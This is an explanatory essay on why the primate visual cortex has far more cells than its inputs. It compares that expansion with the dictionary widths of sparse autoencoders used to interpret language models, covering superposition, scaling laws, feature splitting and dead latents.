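Comparing the two eyes gives a small example. Let L be +1 if a point looks light to the left eye and −1 if it looks dark, and let R be the same for the right eye. A cell that detects agreement between the eyes should respond to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A cell that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of L and R can't do this. The sums for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are negatives of each other, so both can exceed the threshold only if it is below zero. The sums for the other two patterns are also negatives of each other, so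 at least one will exceed any threshold below zero.

Now add two cells with rates that cannot fall below zero. One computes L + R and the other computes −L − R:

| L, R | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 on the sum now separates agreement from disagreement. Without the nonlinearity, the two responses would always cancel. Adding more purely linear cells can average out noise, but it cannot make any new distinction linearly separable.

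The effect of expansion also depends on how it is wired. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analyzed clustered inputs, where each cluster contains noisy versions of one stimulus. They found that expansion through random connections amplifies the differences within a cluster, and amplifies them more when fewer cells are active.

Suppose that each cell in the expanded layer takes a random weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, and that noise changes the input to one that has a correlation of 0.9 with the original. If the threshold lets half of the cells fire, about 14% of the active cells drop out when the noise is added. If only 5% of the cells fire, about 36% drop out, because a larger share of the active cells are close to the threshold. These percentages do not depend on the number of cells, so adding cells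 does not make the code more stable. The sparse code still has an advantage, since two unrelated stimuli share only 5% of their active cells instead of half.

Connections that reflect the clusters work better. Babadi and Sompolinsky showed that very sparse expanded codes with such connections reduce both variability within clusters and excess overlap between them. However, the brain would first have to learn where the clusters are. In their course slides on this work, *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, Mao and Ryali object that the learned version assumes that every cluster's center is known. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* examines how synapses could learn this structure from noisy inputs.

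The theory is meant to apply to several systems besides V1, including the cerebellum and the sense of smell. Baldi and Vershynin note that in flies, about 50 clusters of odor inputs feed about 2,500 cells in the mushroom body. An odor activates 59% of the neurons that carry the input but only 6% of the mushroom body cells. The similarity between these systems suggests that expansion has some general use. Baldi and Vershynin argue that it also makes explanations based only on the statistics of natural images less convincing.

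Their own theorem, however, explains sparseness better than it explains expansion. It concerns how many random inputs a layer can learn to map onto chosen patterns of activity. If there are n input fibers and each cell should fire for a fraction q of K inputs, the mapping is almost certainly possible when

2Kq ln(K/n) < n

and almost certainly impossible when the left side is larger. They cite an estimate that 5 to 10% of V1 cells respond to a natural scene. At those levels, the limit is about four to six inputs per fiber, compared with about one when half the cells respond. But the limit hardly depends on the number of cells in the layer. Baldi and Vershynin suggest that a large layer helps mainly by keeping the patterns for different inputs far apart.

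The most direct evidence on vision comes from Ecke, Papp and Mallot (2021), in *Exploitation of Image Statistics with Sparse Coding in the Case of Stereo Vision*. They trained a sparse coding network on pairs of photographs and used a simple classifier to estimate disparity, the displacement between the two eyes' images, which the brain can use to judge depth. The training and test pairs covered 25 horizontal and 25 vertical displacements, in half-pixel steps. The classifier needed an expanded, highly redundant code to identify the displacement robustly. The number of active coefficients also predicted the size of its error.

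Ecke and colleagues relate this to a calculation by Gardner-Medwin and Barlow, in which each event activates a random subset of cells and confusion arises when the subsets overlap. If each event activates 10 cells out of 100, two events share one cell on average, but if it activates 10 out of 1,000, they share 0.1. In that calculation, population size strongly affected errors, while activity level had only a small effect.

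The evidence that sparse selection helps image classification is mixed. One study that Ecke and colleagues review found that classification improved as the sparsity penalty shrank, and that sparse coding offered no substantial advantage over using the same learned elements as simple filters. Two others found that more sparseness helped, but they used handwritten digits, which are much simpler than natural scenes.

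The readout account does not predict a ratio unless we specify what later areas need to read from V1. For codes that use random connections and keep only the most active cells, *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) relates how large the code must be to the dimension of the input and the smoothness of the function a linear readout must compute. Sinha and Tosh, in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, show that a simple linear function of such a code can estimate how common an input is. Neither result predicts V1's particular ratio. It is also unclear why V1 should do so much of the work of making information linearly readable when later areas could add nonlinear stages of their own, as artificial networks do over many layers.

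### Guiding attention

Zhaoping uses the size of V1 as an argument against efficient coding. An efficient code removes redundancy to send the same information with fewer resources. But the retina already removes much of the largest part of that redundancy, which is between pairs of pixels. For example, if the values of two neighboring pixels are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.95, one pixel supplies about 1.7 bits of information about the other.

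The remaining higher-order structure, such as the alignment of many points along a contour, is worth keeping. A photograph without its pairwise correlations looks somewhat like a line drawing, and we can still recognize the objects in it. V1 also has many more cells than inputs, so it seems an unlikely place to save resources. Zhaoping therefore concludes that V1 must have some other important function.

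Her candidate explanation, which she has developed in other work, is saliency, or how strongly a place in the image attracts attention because it differs from its surroundings. V1 cells suppress neighbors that prefer the same feature. If an image contains one vertical bar among many horizontal ones, the cells responding to the horizontal bars suppress one another, while the cell responding to the vertical bar escapes most of the suppression and fires more strongly. Attention then goes to the place with the most active cell, whichever feature that cell prefers. V1 would need cells for many features at every location, because any of those features might be the one that stands out.

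The best-known evidence for this is that an item shown to one eye can attract attention when all the others are shown to the other eye, even if observers cannot tell that it is different. Many V1 cells respond mainly to one eye, but cells in later areas mostly combine input from both eyes, which suggests that the signal comes from V1.

The experiment supports saliency as a function of V1, but it does not show how many cells that function needs. Twelve orientations, two eyes and two directions of motion would make 48 combinations at each location, but a saliency map might need fewer cells if it represented the features separately. The inference from V1's size to saliency is also an argument by elimination, and ruling out the removal of redundancy still leaves noise, readout and shiftability as other possible explanations.

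Sparse coding theorists can accept most of Zhaoping's premises. They reply that the purpose of V1's code is to make structure explicit, which doesn't require reducing the number of bits. Ecke and colleagues describe sparse coding as a way to represent the higher-order, redundant components of a signal with a small number of specialized units. Suppose that an edge crosses the receptive fields of ten LGN cells. The ten responses together indicate an edge, but a later cell would have to combine all ten to detect it. A V1 cell tuned to that edge provides the same information in one response. This saves no bits, but it makes the higher-order structure that Zhaoping considers useful easier to use.

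Barlow's views changed similarly. According to Ecke and colleagues, he first argued that removing redundancy makes information more accessible, just as a needle is easier to find in a smaller haystack. He later worried that in a compact code, events that occur together would interfere with each other. Zhu and Rozell also treat efficiency as one of several goals, along with stability and simple decoding by later areas.

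The reply answers Zhaoping's argument, but it makes sparse coding harder to test. We can count bits, and when Berkes and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose the size of a dictionary, they got ratios no higher than 1.3. We have no comparable measure of how explicit a code is unless we specify which structures later areas need. This version of the sparse coding account doesn't specify them, and neither does the readout account.

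### Telling the accounts apart

Silencing a random fraction of V1 cells with light, which acts much faster than a drug, would test whether the remaining cells compensate. If each cell's response is just a weighted sum of the input, the remaining cells' responses should stay the same, and a fixed decoder would make larger errors. If the cells compensate, they should almost immediately respond more strongly to the patterns that the silenced cells preferred. But compensation would not show that V1 is large because cells die, since sparse coding can also produce it. Barrett and colleagues' V1 model is a sparse coding model, and the same competition that lets its cells suppress one another lets them take over for a silenced cell.

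Averaging each cell's response over many repetitions of the same image would help to distinguish the noise explanation from the readout explanation. This removes independent noise, so if the extra V1 cells only reduce that noise, a linear decoder should then do about as well with a small, varied sample of cells as with a large one. If the larger sample still makes disparity or object category easier to read out, the extra cells are adding useful nonlinear combinations. The test would need new images, because a decoder with more inputs can fit the training images better by chance.

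One test of saliency is to change only the surroundings of a local image and compare how strongly a V1 cell responds to that image with how quickly an animal looks at it. Faster looks where responses are stronger would support saliency, though cells that compete to represent the image can also respond less when their surroundings are uniform. To connect saliency with V1's size, an experiment would have to remove some of the cells tuned to one feature and show that the feature stops attracting attention well before the animal loses the ability to see it.

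The expansion ratio is higher at the center of gaze than in the periphery, and Stevens inferred that it varies fourfold across primates. Greater accuracy or more demanding readout at the center of gaze could explain the difference between center and periphery. Insurance against random cell death gives no obvious reason for that difference, and saliency does not fit it easily either, since a system that decides where to look next depends heavily on the periphery.

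Most of these accounts are compatible. The same cells could average out noise, compensate for losses and make disparity easier to read, so V1 would only need to meet the largest ratio that any one use requires, not the sum of them. Some of the benefits compete, however. Averaging works best when many cells contribute, while sparse selection silences most of them. Lörincz and colleagues find that noise can also activate extra units in a sparse code, so the code takes more steps to settle. Saliency conflicts with the fixed linear readout that Barrett and colleagues assume, because if a cell fires less when its neighbors respond to the same feature, a decoder that ignores the neighbors will underestimate the image's contrast.

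## Expansion factors in sparse autoencoders and the comparison with V1

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use overcomplete sparse codes, in the form of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity inside a network as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. The dictionary's size, unlike the number of cells in V1, is a design choice. The sizes researchers have tried cover nearly the whole range of published ratios for V1, which raises the question of whether the biological number can inform the artificial one.

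### Superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A language model produces such a list for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A single number can stand for several unrelated concepts, which makes the model hard to read. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

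One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Korean. Each feature has its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) describe these directions as an overcomplete set in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

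Superposition is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or 0.02. If 50 features are active, each with a strength of 1, the dot product of the activations with one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a random error of about √50/48, or 0.15. With 1,000 active features, the error would be about 0.66, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

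The size of this error does not depend on how many features exist, but with more features, more absent ones look active by chance. With 50 active features and a cutoff of 0.5, about 6 absent features out of 16,384 would look active. Out of 1,048,576, about 360 would, which is seven times the number of active features. With that many features, taking a dot product with each direction and applying a fixed cutoff is not enough to recover the active ones.

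### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. One classic use is compression, in which the data pass through a narrow middle layer. As *Position* (2025) explains, the middle layer of a sparse autoencoder can be wider than its input, because only a few of its units, the latents, can be active at once. Early versions learned edges when researchers trained them directly on images.

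To study a language model, researchers train the autoencoder on the model's activations, x. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as a baseline, an encoder computes the latents z, and a decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one element of the dictionary. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the constants to minimize

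loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

This is essentially the energy function of sparse coding, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the two methods share the "same basic mathematical template". Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for every input, which, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the coefficients in a single pass, so its latents cannot compete with one another while it processes an input.

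With the three elements at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, a single encoder pass can compute some sparse coefficients exactly but not others. Let the input be (x₁, x₂), with neither number negative. The exact coefficient of the 0-degree element is x₁ − x₂ when this is positive and 0 otherwise, which an encoder can compute using the weights (1, −1) and a ReLU. These weights differ from the element itself, (1, 0), because they also subtract the overlap with the middle element. The exact coefficient of the middle element is √2 times the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can compute that. We could choose weights and a bias that make this latent 0 at 0 and 90 degrees and 1 at 45 degrees for inputs of length 1, but for an input of length 2 at 45 degrees, the latent would then be about 4.4 instead of 2.

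Real encoders also differ from their decoders. When the researcher Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' experiment, the encoder and decoder weights of a latent had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. (Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1.)

Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker, single-pass method because they wanted to train on 8 billion examples and worried that a slower, more powerful method might recover features the network could not use. A single pass is closer to what the network's own layers can compute.

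Newer sparse autoencoders change how the encoder selects latents. Gao and colleagues' TopK version keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and does not shrink the active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and training penalizes the number of active latents.

### Calculating the expansion factor

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines it the other way round, as the number by which the designer multiplies the dimension to get the width. For activations with 2,304 dimensions, as in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B,

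16,384/2,304 ≈ 7.1

1,048,576/2,304 ≈ 455

These are the smallest and largest widths for that model in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google released in 2024, according to the copy of its model card in AlphaNeural's *Gemma Scope*.

Published expansion factors vary widely, and we cannot calculate the factors for some of the largest dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained one on OpenAI's GPT-4, but neither company has published its model's dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionary widths in a controlled experiment on GPT-2, a small open model.

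| Autoencoders | Activation dimensions | Latents | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 512 | 512–131,072 | 1–256, mainly 8 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Not published | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | Unknown |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | Not published | 16 million | Unknown |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384–1,048,576 | 7.1–455 |
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 | 768 | 768–98,304 | 1–128 |

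*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates expansion factors of 83, 333 and 2,833 for Claude 3 Sonnet, assuming that its activations have about 12,000 dimensions. A reader who replied to the post guesses closer to 8,200 dimensions, which would raise the largest factor to about 4,100. The largest factor would be far above any estimate for V1 under either guess.

### How designers choose the width

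Computing power limits the expansion factor in practice. The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pair of latent and dimension. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents for 2,304 dimensions therefore has 4.8 billion weights, almost twice as many as the parameters of Gemma 2 2B, although it describes only one of that model's layers.

Wider autoencoders also need more training data. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so Templeton and colleagues looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders until they stopped improving, which for GPT-4 took a number of tokens proportional to about the 0.65 power of the number of latents. By that estimate, doubling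 the width requires about 1.6 times as much data and three times as much compute.

Gao and colleagues object to choosing the width by loss alone at a fixed budget. A wider autoencoder has more ways to choose its active latents, so it can reach a lower error without having found better features. They therefore fitted a scaling law that separates the number of latents n from the number of active latents k. With natural logarithms, the error L is

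ln L₁ = −0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n

ln L₂ = −1.32 − 0.085 ln k

L = L₁ + L₂

L₂ is the part of the error that widening cannot remove. The scale is set so that always guessing the average activation has an error of 100%. For GPT-4, the formula gives:

| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 51% | 43% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

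Using four times as many active latents (k) reduces the error about as much as making the dictionary eight times as wide. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain some of the error that remains at any width. The law applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

The diminishing returns appear in smaller models too. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Leask and colleagues, going from 3,072 to 98,304 latents reduced the squared error from 1.89 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44. The last doubling removed only 6% of the remaining error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted power laws to the error of autoencoders for scientific abstracts. With 16 active latents, the error was proportional to n^(−0.12) for astronomy and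 n^(−0.13) for computer science, where n is the total number of latents. Halving the error would take roughly 200 to 300 times as many latents.

None of these curves has a minimum, so they can't be used to choose a correct width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, by having an element for every possible direction, but would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations. They therefore also tested whether latents corresponded to known features, had simple explanations, and affected only a few of the model's predictions. Wider autoencoders generally did better on these measures. But an autoencoder can score well on such tests and still make large errors. When reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model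 trained with 10% of the computation.

More recently, developers have released autoencoders in several widths and let users choose. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At selected layers, every model has autoencoders with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents. For a given width, the expansion factor therefore falls as the model grows. A million latents would be a factor of 1,024 for activations with 1,024 dimensions, but only 256 for activations with 4,096.

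In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, wider autoencoders reconstructed the activations better, but width had little effect on how accurately another model could explain what each latent responds to. McDougall and colleagues add that researchers still have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality. The release also includes transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The team offers these in a similar range of sizes instead of recommending a single expansion factor.

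### What the additional latents represent

A broad latent in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. With 4,096 latents, they found three, of which one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more.

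Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a network has an ideal set of "true features" and that a small dictionary merges similar ones. If so, a designer would not need to know the exact number of features, because a smaller dictionary would still give a useful summary. But they also considered that there might be no correct number. Their larger dictionaries had hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. The network may represent these cases separately, which would sharpen its predictions of the next word. Alternatively, the sparsity penalty may have combined two independent features, "the" and "physics", into one latent.

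Leask and colleagues illustrate such combinations with colored shapes. Three colors and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum of the coefficients is 2. A single latent for blue squares would point halfway between them, with a coefficient of √2, about 1.41. This reduces the number of active latents and the sum of their coefficients, but covering every combination takes nine latents. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, 200 latents could become 10,000, even though the data contain no new features.

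Sparsity also causes feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024. Suppose that a network has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Text about dogs activates both, so the autoencoder can use fewer latents if its dog latent includes the animal direction and its animal latent stays inactive whenever the text is about dogs. A researcher who relied on the animal latent to find every mention of an animal would miss the dogs. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

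Leask and colleagues transferred latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They called a latent "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding novel latents usually reduced the reconstruction error. The others mostly repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, so adding them usually increased the error unless the similar latents were removed first.

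Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 (43%) were novel relative to a smaller autoencoder with 768 latents. One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart in the smaller autoencoder. On text that activated this latent, the smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 and the larger one's was 2.52. Small autoencoders therefore miss some features altogether, rather than just describing them more coarsely.

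Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 elements of a large dictionary, to see whether those elements were combinations of simpler ones. It had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each element. The element for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right element out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the elements, so they were only partly combinations of these simpler parts.

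Larger dictionaries contain new features, finer versions of those in smaller dictionaries, and combinations of features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, though they tested only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those of Templeton and colleagues.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general latents general. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. Suppose the animal latent is in the first part and the dog latent is not. If the animal latent is inactive on a text about dogs, the first part's reconstruction error increases. For perpendicular animal and dog-specific features of length 1, the squared error is 2 when the animal latent is inactive and 1 when it is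 active. Once it is active, the dog latent only has to add what is specific to dogs.

Gemma Scope 2 uses this method. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* says that the method helps autoencoders find more useful concepts and resolves flaws, but McDougall and colleagues list whether it solves splitting as an open question.

### Unused latents

Some latents in a wide dictionary never become active. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not respond to any of 10 million tokens:

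| Latents | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many latents in use. Counting only the latents in use, its expansion factor was about a third of the nominal one, whatever the dimension of the activations. The number in use is not exact, because a latent for something that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

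Dead latents are largely a training problem. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder by giving the encoder and decoder the same initial weights and by training dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A high proportion of dead latents therefore does not show that the network has run out of features.

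### Latents spent on continuous features

Some features vary continuously, and a dictionary can use any number of latents to describe one of them more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) demonstrated this with points on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. The autoencoder divided the circle into arcs, with different latents active on each, and the loss kept falling gradually until there were dozens of latents. The same effect appeared in the earlier calculation of how well the closest of several evenly spaced elements fits an input.

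The danger is that common continuous features take latents away from rare ones. Suppose that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when n latents describe it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

(number of latents)^((1+β)/(1+α))

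With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would find only about 5.4 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found about 3 million features, because that feature took up most of the dictionary.

They do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way, since nobody has measured α or β for a language model. One of their experiments suggests that the problem may be limited, because the autoencoders stopped dividing the feature into ever finer pieces when the points also varied in their distance from the center. This may be because a single-pass encoder is too weak to handle inputs of different lengths, so a latent whose threshold suits one length responds much too strongly to an input twice as long.

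### Who compares sparse autoencoders with V1

Researchers mostly mention V1 when they describe where sparse autoencoders came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method's history through Barlow's theory of sparse representation in the brain and Olshausen and Field's work on V1, and describes sparse autoencoders as "a modern algorithm" for the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the earlier version of Huben and colleagues' paper, says that similar methods have helped with "understanding neurons in the visual cortex". Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* says it builds on work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics, and Leask and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field when they define sparse dictionary learning.

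These works compare the methods. None of them uses the number of cells in V1 to argue for a particular width. The inference is tempting all the same, because Barlow's range for the macaque, 57:1 to 214:1, lies well within the factors that Gemma Scope offers. It would have to rest on three premises:

1. V1's expansion ratio and an autoencoder's expansion factor measure the same thing.
2. Both are large because the input has many possible causes, of which only a few are present at a time.
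3. V1's ratio can therefore guide the choice of an autoencoder's width.

### Do the two ratios measure the same thing?

The comparison treats LGN fibers like activation dimensions and V1 cells like latents. The number of fibers is a doubtful measure of dimension because many fibers overlap or form ON–OFF pairs, and V1 can extract more than one value from each fiber over time. Activation dimensions avoid some of these problems, since each dimension can be positive or negative and the autoencoder receives one fixed list of numbers for each token. But activation dimensions can also be correlated. If activations with 2,304 dimensions varied appreciably in only 1,000 independent directions, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would be about 16 times overcomplete instead of 7.

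The numerators, V1 cells and latents, differ more. Counts of V1 cells include inhibitory cells and cells that mainly receive signals from other V1 cells, whereas every latent receives the activations directly and none sends a signal to another. Latents are also outside the network they describe, so the language model works the same way with an autoencoder of 16,000 latents, one of a million or none. Removing V1 cells, however, changes what the animal can see.

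The more direct counterpart of V1 in an artificial network would be a layer with more neurons than its input has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder would correspond instead to a dictionary fitted to recordings from V1. If V1 used superposition, that dictionary would need more elements than V1 has cells. The anatomical expansion ratio would then underestimate the number of features, even if every cell belonged to the code.

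The two codes also seem to differ greatly in how many units are active per input. Baldi and Vershynin cite an estimate that 5 to 10% of V1 cells respond to a natural scene. With 100 cells for every input fiber, that would be 5 to 10 active cells per fiber. The widest GPT-2 autoencoder has about 44 active latents for 768 dimensions, or 0.06 per dimension. Minimizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values never requires more than one active element per dimension. The V1 estimate is well above that number, and the autoencoder is far below it.

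Part of this gap could come from how experimenters count active cells. A cell that fires once during several seconds of viewing may count as active even if few cells fire at any one moment. Extra temporal dimensions would also raise the limit for V1. A ratio of 6:1, at the low end for the mouse, would give only 0.3 to 0.6 active cells per fiber. But if the figures for the macaque are even roughly right, most of its active cells are more like a population that jointly encodes the same features than like the few active latents of an autoencoder.

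### Does a large ratio mean many causes?

If a language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a complete dictionary needs a large expansion factor. The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found are evidence that small dictionaries miss some of these features. But a dictionary can also grow by splitting a latent, combining two features or dividing a continuous feature more finely, so having many latents does not show that there are equally many separate causes.

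The case is weaker for V1. When Berkes and colleagues let images determine the size of a dictionary, they got no more than 1.3 elements per dimension. Olshausen and Field's model is not independent evidence of a larger number, because the modeler chooses the size of the dictionary. *Representation Learning* (2019) explicitly describes the model as assuming more coefficients than input dimensions.

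Stevens argues that V1 needs more neurons to represent the orientation of a line more precisely as the eye's resolution improves. This explanation for V1's size hardly depends on the number of causes. Orientation is a continuous feature, so dividing it among more neurons is close to what Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders did with the circle. A fine division could let later areas distinguish small differences in angle. But 30 latents for one circular feature are mostly a nuisance to a researcher reading an autoencoder, because each has to be interpreted separately before anyone notices that they belong together.

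### Could V1's ratio guide the choice?

V1's ratios are compatible with a wide range of sparse autoencoder widths. For 2,304 dimensions, the lowest mouse ratio of 6:1 would give 13,824 latents, and Stevens's human ratio of 356:1 would give 820,224. This is nearly the whole range that Gemma Scope covers, and the comparison provides no basis for choosing which species a language model should resemble.

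The way V1's ratio changes with size is no more helpful. According to Stevens's law, doubling the number of LGN neurons multiplies the number of V1 neurons by 2.83. The reader who replied to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a language model can store may grow with the square of its activation dimension. If so, doubling the dimension would require four times as many latents. Gemma Scope 2 offers the same widths for every model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error, but that does not favor V1's exponent over any other.

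V1 may use some of its extra cells to average out noise, but a sparse autoencoder does not need extra latents for this. A language model gives essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text, and the encoder adds no noise. Copies of a latent would therefore only make the dictionary more work to interpret.

V1 also has to support behavior. Later areas have to respond quickly using whatever cells are available, and they can combine the responses of thousands of cells without anyone having to understand what each cell represents. An autoencoder is useful to a researcher only if people can identify and check what individual latents, or small groups of them, represent. A width that made information easy for another network to use could be a poor choice for this purpose. An animal also has to grow its V1 cells and feed them for life, whereas a research group pays mainly for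 training and can keep several dictionaries of the same layer.

The mathematics of overcomplete codes applies to network activations as well as to images. In both cases, similar elements make it harder to tell which of them caused an input. The rule for selecting active elements also affects how large the dictionary must be. In Rentzeperis and colleagues' models of V1, the usual penalty required about ten times as many elements to reach the same error as CEL0, a penalty that nearly counts active units. Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage for TopK over the basic autoencoder, and it increased with width. It is therefore worth checking whether a better encoder would achieve the same error at the current size before enlarging a dictionary. Models of V1 that separate a feature's amplitude from its phase suggest another way to limit dictionary size, in which a small group of latents could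 jointly represent a continuous feature instead of dividing it into many pieces.

The purpose of the analysis is a better guide to dictionary width than V1 is. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. Michaud and colleagues' model helps explain why the best width depends on the task. If all features are discrete, an autoencoder with N latents learns the N most common ones. With α = 0.5, a feature that is 1,000 times rarer than another is 100 times further down the list, so finding it takes a dictionary about 100 times as wide. A researcher looking for broad topics could therefore start with a small dictionary, while one looking for a rare chemical or an obscure phrase would need a much larger one, even for the same layer of the same model.
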